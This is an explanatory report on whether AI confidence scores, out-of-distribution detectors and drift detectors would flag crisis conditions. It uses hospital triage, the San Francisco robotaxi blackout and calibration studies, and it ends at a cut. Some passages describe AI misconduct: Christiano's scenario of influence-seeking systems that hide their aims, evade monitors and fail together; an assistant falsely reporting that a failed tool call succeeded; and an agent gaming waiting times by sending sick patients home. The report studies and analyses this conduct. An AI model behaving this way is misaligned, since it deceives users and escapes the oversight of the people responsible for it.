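# Whether AI uncertainty estimates and drift detectors would flag crisis conditions

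## How a deployed model can signal unfamiliar conditions

Machine-learning models learn from past data and work well only while new cases resemble it, so engineers attach warning signals to them. An uncertainty estimate, or confidence score, gives the chance that a model's answer is right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector uses a score to flag a single input as unlike a reference set, usually the training data. A drift detector is a statistical test that compares a stream or batch of recent data with a baseline of past data treated as normal. Routine uses of these signals include catching a broken sensor or a new billing code. A pandemic, a blackout or a financial collapse is a harder test, because many systems face unfamiliar conditions at once and the people who would respond to warnings are already busy.

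Hospital triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency as they arrive, is one example. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in three US emergency departments. It estimates each patient's risk of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission from their age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. Fixed cut-offs convert these risks into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5. Nurses see the recommendation within seconds and can overrule it.

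A hypothetical hospital with 200 emergency patients a day uses a similar model, and this example considers only its estimate of who will need a bed. A new respiratory virus has just reached the city. A 45-year-old man arrives with a cough, a mild fever and slightly low oxygen. The model puts his chance of admission at 10%, so its confidence that he will go home is 90%. That estimate would have been good a month earlier, before the virus arrived.

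### Two ways for the data to change

The model receives a triage record, *x*, and predicts the outcome, *y* (admitted or sent home). The label is the true outcome, against which someone later checks the prediction. p(x) is how often each kind of record turns up, and p(y|x) is the chance of each outcome given a particular record. Their product is the joint distribution, p(x, y). Dataset shift is any change in p(x, y) between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use.

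In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose fear of infection keeps people with sprained ankles at home. Older patients who come by ambulance then make up more of the queue, but each is as likely to need a bed as before. The relationship the model learned still holds, though most of its predictions may now be for the kinds of patient it predicts worst.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes: the probability of each outcome for a given input is different, whether or not the mix of inputs has also changed. The man with the cough has the same record as hundreds of training patients who had colds, nine in ten of whom went home. Now that the new virus is circulating, only six in ten patients with that record go home, and nothing in the record shows the change.

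The kind of shift depends partly on what the record contains. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths using patients seen before vaccination, which would badly overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. If the record has no field for vaccination, the same record now corresponds to a lower risk, which is concept shift. If it has that field, much of the change is in how often "vaccinated" appears, which is covariate shift, though a model trained without any vaccinated patients still has no data on how vaccination affects risk.

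Terminology varies across the literature. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, use "data drift" for a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), and "concept drift" for a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, p(y|x). Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, also include prior probability shift, a change in the overall rate of each outcome. An epidemic that fills the wards also causes prior probability shift, but the overall rate can change only if p(x) or p(y|x) changes.

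### The model's own confidence

A typical neural network computes a raw score for each possible answer. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and the largest becomes the confidence (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Because the list of answers is fixed beforehand, a diagnostic model that chooses between influenza, asthma and bacterial pneumonia divides all of its probability among those three, even for a patient who has none of them.

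Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Take 100 patients like the man with the cough, each with a prediction of "goes home" at 90% confidence. If 90 go home, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. After the shift the model still gives 90%, only 60 go home, and the gap is 0.30. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the sum to every level of confidence. It sorts *n* predictions into bands, takes the absolute gap in each band, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of predictions $n_b$ in each:

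$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

If the 100 coughing patients are the only ones, the ECE is 0.30. If there are also 50 patients whose predictions carry 60% confidence, and 30 of those predictions are correct, the ECE falls to (100/150) × 0.30 = 0.20. The gap between confidence and accuracy is still 0.30 for the coughing patients, but the average now includes 50 patients for whom it is zero.

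Confidence would work as an alarm only if it dropped to about 60% for these patients as soon as only 60 in 100 went home. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then return to 0, even though the model had become much less accurate. A low ECE therefore does not imply a good model, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows this with a degenerate case. If 70% of patients go home, a model that answers "home, 70%" for every patient has an ECE of 0 but is no use to a triage nurse. It also could not warn of anything, because its confidence never changes.

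Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so nobody can measure it from one patient. When the patient arrives, the nurse sees only the 90% estimate. She can't compute the expected calibration error (ECE) then, because it requires labels, and the hospital won't learn whether he needed a bed until hours or days later.

### A detector on each patient

An OOD detector scores how unusual the record is and does not predict admission. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a hypothesis test, using a single input, of whether that input came from the same source as the training data.

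One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the centre of the reference data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. For a single measurement, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose temperature and heart rate have a correlation of 0.6 among past patients, since fever quickens the pulse. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.2, while a patient with the same temperature but a pulse two standard deviations below average has a distance of 4.5.

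If a language model reads the nurse's free-text note, the detector can use a different measure, perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts each token (a word or part of one) on average. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the likelihood ratio as the best possible score in theory. This ratio is the probability of the input under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one, and no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs for the same number of false alarms. But calculating it requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and almost nothing is known about those from a virus that arrived last week. Detectors therefore measure how far an input is from familiar data, and they work best when that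 distance is large. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separates "far" out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are easy to detect, from "near" ones, which lie close to the edge of the training data and are easy to mistake for it. A photograph of a shoe given to a model that reads handwritten digits is a far input, while a patient whose new infection looks like a cold is a very near one.

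### Thresholds and the trouble with rare events

To turn a score into an alarm, someone picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. A flag on a familiar input is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also produces more false alarms.

Studies often report two figures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Medical papers also use AUROC to measure the prediction itself, where it is the chance that a model ranks a patient who needed admission above one who did not. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Lower is better, and a useless detector scores about 0.95.

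AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a deployed detector runs at only one, and its users must deal with the false alarms it raises there. Suppose that the hospital sees 10,000 patients in the first fifty days of the epidemic, 20 of whom have the new disease, and that the detector's scores for patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to an FPR95 of 5%, and an AUROC of 0.95 to an FPR95 of about 25%.

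| AUROC | Threshold | New-disease patients flagged (of 20) | Other patients flagged (of 9,980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | catches 95% of the unfamiliar | 19 | about 500 | about 4% |
| 0.95 | catches 95% of the unfamiliar | 19 | about 2,470 | under 1% |
| 0.99 | flags 1 familiar patient in 1,000 | about 12 | about 10 | about 54% |
| 0.95 | flags 1 familiar patient in 1,000 | about 4 | about 10 | about 30% |

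Even the excellent detector in the top row raises ten false alarms a day, against one real case every two or three days. A nurse who followed up every flag would find the new disease about once in 27 attempts, and would probably stop following them up. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this problem, because neither depends on how rare the unfamiliar inputs are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Unfamiliar inputs can also be much more common in tests than in a hospital. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one anomalous example for every five ordinary ones, compared with one for about every five hundred here. At the 2018 paper's ratio, the top-row detector's flags would be right almost four times in five.

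The stricter threshold in the third row looks more practical. It misses eight of the twenty patients, but staff can investigate ten false alarms in fifty days. The hospital can set this false alarm rate by running the detector on past patients, but it cannot know what share of new-disease patients the detector will catch until there are some.

The top-row detector's flags become mostly correct once the disease is widespread, but by then staff already know about it. When half of the day's 200 patients have the disease, the detector flags 95 of the 100 who have it and 5 of the 100 who don't, so 95% of its flags are correct.

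### A detector on the week's patients

A drift detector examines a window of samples together. One patient with a cough is not unusual, but 420 patients with coughs among 1,400 seen in a week may be, if the usual number is 140. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) describes checking a data stream sample by sample or window by window, and considers the single-sample test poorly suited to detecting distribution shifts.

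The population stability index (PSI) is a simple drift detector that measures how much the mix of patients has changed from a baseline. For each category of patient, it subtracts the baseline share from the recent share, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the recent share divided by the baseline share. The index is the sum of these products. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and values above 0.25 as substantial. If the share of patients with coughs rises from 10% to 30%, and all other patients form a single second category, the index is 0.27. A rise to 20% gives only 0.08, below both cut-offs, although such a doubling among 1,400 patients is far too large to be chance. A significance test would have caught the doubling,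 but it would also raise an alarm every winter when influenza returns.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of test. A fixed baseline, such as the training data, lets small changes accumulate until they are detectable, but it also keeps triggering alarms about changes that everyone has long accepted. An updated baseline, such as the previous three months of data, stops these repeated alarms, but the epidemic gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. Some methods also carry past results forward. For example, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) algorithm, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues list among the tools for live monitoring, adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

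Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm. If the share of coughs rises from 10% to 12%, then 20%, then 30% over three weeks, and the hospital computes the index every Sunday with an alarm at 0.25, the delay is 21 days, or 4,200 patients. An OOD detector can in principle flag the first of those patients.

Drift detectors can also watch the model's error rate, but that again means waiting for labels. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring the spread of predicted risks, the pattern of confidence scores, and statistics of the inputs as substitutes until the labels arrive. In the example, these would change because the virus brings more coughing patients as well as sicker ones. If the virus had only made the usual number of coughing patients sicker, the records and the model's predictions would look the same as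 before.

### What a system can do with a warning

Doctors tend to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which can keep making confident errors when the context has changed. Designers can add some of this caution by making an alarm for unfamiliar conditions trigger an action.

Deferral means handing the decision to a human. Guo and colleagues, for example, propose passing control to doctors whenever a diagnostic network has low confidence. For the man with the cough, the screen would show no urgency level and prompt the nurse to assess him unaided. Abstention means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone is there to take over, as when a chatbot replies "I don't know". A fallback is the default action a system takes when uncertain, such as stopping or switching off. A triage system might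 fall back on assigning level 2 to every patient whose urgency is uncertain, a cautious choice for each patient that would be unworkable when the waiting room is full.

Agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps, can fail without showing low confidence. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues a goal in new conditions that matched the intended goal only in training. For example, an agent that manages hospital beds might learn to keep waiting times short because short waits went together with good care in its training data. In the epidemic, it could keep waits short by sending sick people home and still do well by its own measure.

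### Why a crisis differs from ordinary drift

The change in a crisis is large, which should make it easier to detect. But it has few precedents, so there is little data to set thresholds with or learn from afterwards. Retraining does not quickly solve this. Williams and colleagues note that when a model retrains on all earlier data, a large recent shift can remain badly underrepresented; three weeks of epidemic data added to six years of records are about 1% of the total.

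A shared shift is one change in the world that reaches many AI systems at the same time. Duckworth and colleagues describe the COVID-19 pandemic as a severe and abrupt change across industries from finance to health care. A recession affects lenders similarly. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the macroeconomic environment as a common case of concept shift, and such a change reaches every bank's scoring model in the same quarter. Shared shifts strain deferral, which depends on somebody having time for the deferred cases. With the top-row detector from the table, the triage model defers about ten patients a day in ordinary times and a hundred a day once half of the patients have the disease. Meanwhile, every other hospital in the region makes the same demand on its own staff and on the same few specialists.

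An emergency mode is a protection that does not rely on the model's signals. A person or institution switches on a different set of operating rules. The hospital's director might order that every patient with a cough see a nurse in a separate room, whatever level the screen shows. The order works even if the model's confidence stays at 90%, provided the director has learned of the epidemic some other way.

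## Four answers to the question and the case for each

Shared shifts are central to Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), a well-known account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. It describes many automated systems failing together during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A reliable alarm for unfamiliar conditions would interrupt that sequence before one failure led to the next. Researchers, engineers and lawyers have given four answers on whether such an alarm exists and whether it would be enough. Most of them were writing about narrower subjects, such as chatbot monitoring or driverless taxis, so their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover a general crisis.

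### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), begins with training, in which developers search over a huge number of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. He does not know how often training would produce such systems, but any that appeared would make themselves useful and look harmless while companies, police forces and armies came to depend on them.

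In Christiano's scenario, a system would occasionally fail badly in public. For example, an automated corporation might take the money and run. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to measure it, and reducing it might be expensive. They would also fix the small failures, and Christiano warns that doing this well could leave them without any "medium-sized warning shots". Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together, which he calls a correlated automation failure.

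From then on, he argues, influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well, because they care more about their position after a catastrophe than about cooperating with existing institutions. This step is open to doubt, since the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a "period of heightened vulnerability". In his scenario, a local shock causes a few systems to fail. Their failures enlarge the shock, which pushes more systems further from their training conditions, and those fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. He finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

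An alarm could limit the spread of failures if it led a system in unfamiliar conditions to stop or hand over control safely, because the system's errors would then not add to the shock. Alarms in smaller emergencies might also provide some of the missing warnings. Alarms would be much less useful against a system that deliberately seeks influence. Christiano argues that suppressing such systems requires some knowledge advantage over them, and that a system able to outthink its overseers could avoid detection.

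### The case that the tools would flag a crisis

Simple statistics support the optimistic answer. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the number of cases a test needs falls roughly with the square of the size of the change. In the hospital example, 10% of patients normally have coughs and 200 patients arrive each day. A test that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks and catches a real change 95% of the time needs more than 5,000 patients, or nearly four weeks of arrivals, to detect a rise to 12%. To detect a rise to 30%, it needs fewer than 100, or half a day's arrivals. If a crisis changes the inputs a great deal, a drift detector should therefore catch it sooner than it would catch smaller changes.

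The detector can also flag a change without identifying its cause. The number of recorded coughs rises whether the cause is a virus, wildfire smoke or a new way of filling in the form, so the detector can flag the effects of a virus that nobody foresaw.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots and other language model systems. Developers often pair a language model with a guard model, trained on labelled conversations to tell safe ones from unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues argue that many failures occur in situations the developers never foresaw, so the guard model's training data contains nothing like them. In their example, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeds, and these conversations are all labelled safe. When a call later fails and the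 assistant tells the user it worked, the guard model passes the conversation because it has learned to treat tool calls as safe. An OOD detector can flag the conversation because the error message is unlike anything in the training data, even though nothing in the detector represents lying.

They propose flagging a conversation if the answer to either of two questions is no: "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" They test this on a benchmark called MOOD. Developers can keep adding known failures to the training data, but some surprises will always remain. Repairing the model is also often harder than monitoring it. Feng and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. After years of research, they write, the most promising defences still rely on monitoring.

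They concede that many unfamiliar conversations are harmless. Some false alarms may be acceptable if the detector catches a catastrophic failure, and developers can add the harmless conversations to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. This remedy works better in ordinary times than in a crisis. In the first week of an epidemic, staff do not yet know which unfamiliar patients are safe to treat as normal, and they have little time to find out.

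The case for monitoring also rests on what happens without it. Chip Huyen's *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a note for a Stanford course, opens with a company that bought a model to predict next week's demand for each grocery item and was very happy with its performance. A year later the company's numbers had fallen, and the model was consistently overestimating demand for some items. A company with no monitor eventually learns about drift from its losses. In a hospital those losses would include patients the model had wrongly marked as fit to go home, so even a mediocre detector might be worth having.

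### The case that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the most popular family of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors altogether. These detectors are meant to show whether an input came from a different source than the training data, and they reuse a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes. Some measure how far the input's features (the numbers a network computes just before it scores the classes) lie from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which class to pick. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different source, and that there is "no easy fix".

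Their main reason is that a classifier learns only what helps to separate its own classes. One trained on cars and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a vehicle. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label it a truck. The triage model could fail in the same way. Suppose the new virus causes patients to lose their sense of smell and the nurses record this. That symptom had no bearing on admission among past patients, so the model learned to ignore it. The symptom is in the record but not in the model's features, so no score computed from those features can reflect it.

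Even when the features contain the clue, the detector may dilute it. Li and colleagues point out that only a few features distinguish any particular kind of unfamiliar input, and that a general distance measure also counts all the others. For example, if a familiar input has *d* independent features that follow bell curves, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre averages *d*, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. An input displaced by four standard deviations in one feature has an average squared distance of *d* + 16. With two features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 2, so an extra 16 is obvious. With 512 features, it is 32, so an extra 16 is too small to stand out. A detector that used only the right feature would work very well, but choosing that feature requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

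A model's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether a case is new. If a patient has a familiar illness but is on the borderline of needing a bed, the model is unsure and the case looks new. A patient whose new infection resembles a cold gets a confident prediction, so the infection looks familiar. Li and colleagues argue that the usual improvements do not remove this mismatch. They consider larger models, groups of models whose disagreement serves as a warning, training on sample outliers, and an extra class for "unseen" inputs.

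Li and colleagues think detection is possible in principle, since a dog should clearly be distinguishable from a truck. They also see limits in generative models, which learn what the inputs look like. But their main argument is about detectors that check single inputs through a classifier. It barely applies to a drift detector that compares raw records week to week, because a count of coughs does not depend on what the triage model has learned.

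A broader objection does apply to drift detectors, because an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a harmful one. A covariate shift can leave every risk estimate correct, and a concept shift can make the estimates wrong while the records look normal. An online discussion among alignment researchers and enthusiasts, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, raises a similar difficulty in robotics. One contributor imagines a factory robot with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If the autoencoder loses too much when compressing the scene, a simpler controller takes over and stops the hardware. The reply is that this requires reliable detection of off-distribution cases, and that "off-distribution" may not be quite the right concept. The robot might stop needlessly because a wall was repainted, but keep moving when a worker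 kneels where a crate usually stands, because the scene has changed very little.

### The case that the human response is the bottleneck

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, in comments reported by Fortune. He explained that such cars generally stop and request help from remote staff when they are unsure, and that Waymo could not help so many at once. Waymo's account partly supports his. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and Waymo acknowledged that it could not keep up with these requests, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). However, Waymo's *Autonomously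 navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark lights.

In Koopman's view, the cars were cautious, as their designers intended, and that caution caused the trouble. The same could happen with any system that defers to people, because companies hire enough staff for ordinary days, when their systems get confused at different times rather than all at once. Better detectors would not fix this, and more sensitive ones would lengthen the queue of requests for human help. Stopping to wait for an answer can also be dangerous. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis causing obstructions during an earthquake, flood or fire.

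Koopman's view still leaves room for detection, because he thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems. To do that, a company has to spot a pattern across its fleet, which is what a drift detector monitoring the rate of help requests is meant to do. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he also argued that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company could cope with an earthquake.

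One reply to Koopman is that a company can reduce the number of requests its cars send instead of hiring more people to answer them. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was updating its cars with more context about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. If this works, part of the problem was that the cars detected dark signals but lacked the information about the wider outage that would have let them proceed without requesting help. However, people have fewer chances to correct a car that sends fewer requests.

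### The case for declaring the crisis from outside

Two law professors, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), had already proposed a different arrangement in *Regulating Robotaxis*, drafted by October 2025. Under their proposal, emergency management officials would be able to temporarily control how robotaxis are deployed in an evacuation. Companies would have to prioritize ride requests from the evacuation zone and carry those passengers free, and public authorities could reimburse the companies.

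They argue that a profit-maximising company adds vehicles only until the next one would cost more than it earns, so it will not keep a large reserve that sits idle until a disaster. Higher fares in an emergency could help pay for a reserve, but most US states ban price-gouging. A company has the same reason not to pay for spare remote staff, which would explain the shortage Koopman described.

Walker Smith and Wansley also want officials to test the arrangements before an emergency. Companies would take part in simulations to show that they had enough vehicles and a "break-the-glass" plan for exceptional conditions. The simulations would test whether the cars still worked if every lane carried traffic out of the city, if police officers were directing traffic by hand at hundreds of intersections, or if the remote assistants had more requests than they could answer. After the blackout, Wansley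 repeated the message on LinkedIn, writing, "Robotaxi companies and regulators need to be planning now for emergencies!"

The article is about transport law, not OOD detectors, but its approach would suit other AI systems. Officials can learn of a hurricane from a forecast, or of a blackout from the power company, before most of the affected systems receive any unusual input. They can then change the rules for all of the systems with one order, so each system doesn't have to request help separately.

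Its weakness is that it depends on officials and on communications. Officials have to learn of the crisis, have the authority to act, and be willing to use it early. Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, wrote that local officials are often among the best informed people in this field but the least empowered. He also speculated that Waymo's cars could not have received remote help if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications. An order to switch modes would not have reached them either, so they would have needed a stored rule for losing contact, triggered by their own sensors.

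### Where the answers fit together and where they part

These answers are largely compatible. A hospital could accept everything that Li and colleagues write about classifiers and still run a drift detector on its raw records. Koopman's diagnosis assumes that the cars recognised a problem. He asks regulators to demand proof in advance, and Walker Smith and Wansley, who list overwhelmed remote assistants among the hazards of an emergency, want the same kind of proof. A city could pay for detectors, extra staff and emergency powers together, though several protections are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Axios reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A failure like that can block a car's request for help, the reply from staff and an official's order at once.

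The answers conflict when someone has to decide which protection to rely on, and that decision depends on three disputed points:

- Whether one model's signals respond to unfamiliar conditions. Feng and colleagues expect OOD detectors to catch some failures that a guard model misses. Li and colleagues expect detectors built on classifiers to miss unfamiliar inputs whenever the classifier never learned what makes them different. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is a further difficulty, because it may have no reason to ask for help.

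- Whether the operator finds out in time. The statistical argument for drift detectors is strong when a crisis changes the inputs suddenly. It is weak when only the outcomes change, since the operator must then wait for labels, and when the change is slow enough for an updated baseline to absorb it.

- Whether finding out helps. An early warning is valuable if staff have time to answer it or if the system has a safe fallback. If neither is true, Koopman's argument implies that more warnings would mean more stopped cars, and the most useful preparation would be a set of emergency rules that the cars could follow without asking anyone.

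## Whether a model's confidence falls when conditions change

Confidence is the easiest warning signal to get, because almost every classifier already produces it. To be useful in a crisis, it has to fall far enough to make someone act when the model starts making more mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on images, and found that confidence usually falls, but by much less than accuracy.

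### How an unusual input changes the number

Softmax calculates confidence only from the differences between a model's scores. In the triage example, if the score for "goes home" is 2.2 higher than the score for "admitted", the model's confidence in "goes home" is about 90%. If the gap is 0.4, it is about 60%. The formula has no term for how many similar patients were in the training data, so an unfamiliar patient lowers the confidence only if something in the record narrows the gap.

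A model can be more confident about an unusual record than a typical one. In many networks, the last step is a weighted sum of features, so a patient whose features are all twice as extreme as another's gets about twice the gap between the two class scores. Doubling the gap from 2.2 to 4.4 raises confidence from 90% to 99%, although the training data probably held fewer patients like the more extreme one.

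Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes describe a small model that learns one stretch of a sine wave. Its estimated error grows as soon as the inputs leave that stretch, as engineers would want. But the notes also describe a network trained on handwritten digits that assigns very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing.

### Three ways to correct it

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished model. An engineer sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, divides every score by a single number *T*, the temperature, and then applies softmax. She keeps the value of *T* that gives the highest probability to the outcomes that actually occurred:

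$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the scores for case *i* and $y_i$ is its true outcome. A temperature of 2 halves the gap of 2.2 and turns 90% confidence into 75%. The preferred answer stays the same, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which is largest. After this the temperature is fixed.

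A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting points, runs all of them on each case and averages their probabilities. The copies agree where the training data determined the answer. Elsewhere they may disagree, because they may have learned different rules that worked equally well in training. If five copies estimate the chance of going home at 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the average is 59%. An ensemble would not help with the man with the cough, because all five copies learned from the same past patients with colds and would give about 90%.

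A Gaussian-process head replaces the network's last layer. An ordinary last layer learns one formula for turning features into scores, while a Gaussian process keeps a range of formulas that fit the training data. For each new case, the network computes the features, and the head uses a similarity measure called a kernel to compare them with a set of reference points. This gives an average score and a spread, which is wider for a case unlike the reference points. The head then samples many scores from that range, applies softmax to each and averages the results. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 between their scores would ordinarily give 90% confidence, but if the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the averaged confidence is about 74%. The head works only from the network's features, so it has the same weakness that Li and colleagues found in detectors built on classifiers.

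### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of such methods under dataset shift. They trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000, and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The distortions changed the images but not their correct labels, so this was covariate shift. They also tested the methods on news posts, bacterial DNA and 37 million records of online advertisements. In the advertising records, they replaced category values at random to imitate changing data.

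The uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whichever method the team used. If confidence had fallen in step with accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) would have stayed flat. The table gives the ECE for the median altered version of each dataset and, after the slash, for the version three-quarters of the way towards the worst. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages several runs.

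| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

The ImageNet results are probably the best evidence for using confidence as an alarm. On three-quarters of the distorted versions, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.05 or less. Having more filters does not explain this, because single networks with twice as many did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

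The advertisement data look more like a hospital's triage records, since both mix numbers with categories. On these data, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was no better than plain softmax's, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction. For the DNA test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that included sequences from 60 other classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

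In early tests on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process used as the last layer did no better than the other methods that modified only that layer. The team also found Gaussian processes hard to train on ImageNet and the advertisement data.

### Newer models and more realistic changes

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On ImageNet-V2, a real-world variation on the original test set, calibration improved for the newer models, whose ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, and worsened for three older models, whose ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

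Much of the improvement in newer models comes from their starting out too cautious. Such a model can lose several points of accuracy before it becomes overconfident, and its ECE falls in the meantime. Part of the improvement does reflect a better response to change, since the newer models' confidence rose less relative to accuracy than that of the older models.

Calibrating the model on ordinary data removes that margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on normal photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer models, all four correction methods that Hekler and colleagues tried made calibration worse than no correction at the two highest levels of distortion. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at those levels. Calibrating a model for ordinary conditions may therefore make it more overconfident in extreme ones.

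Artificial blur only roughly imitates real change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used natural shifts in eight tasks, including new scanners for mammograms, different staining of tissue slides and eye photographs from other countries. They trained 420 models and combined five ways of training with ten ways of correcting confidence afterwards. Models that started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. They still benefited from correction, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

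Three things helped:

- For a single model, the most reliable step was to add unrelated images to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary ones. The team used photographs of textures and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.
- Two changes to training worked well together. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the right class with something slightly lower, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Without any later correction, the combination halved the ECE on two of the datasets compared with standard training, and it had the lowest ECE of the training methods on seven of the eight.
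- Ensembles of three models improved calibration under shift whatever else the team did. They worked best when each member had its own temperature before the averaging. Adding the texture images to an ensemble's calibration data often made things worse.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so the texture images can help only by raising the temperature for every input. This makes the model less confident on all inputs, including familiar cases, which fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on normal data. The higher temperature gives a doctor a better-calibrated confidence score after the scanner changes, but it doesn't make the score drop when the change happens.

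### Satellite images under cloud

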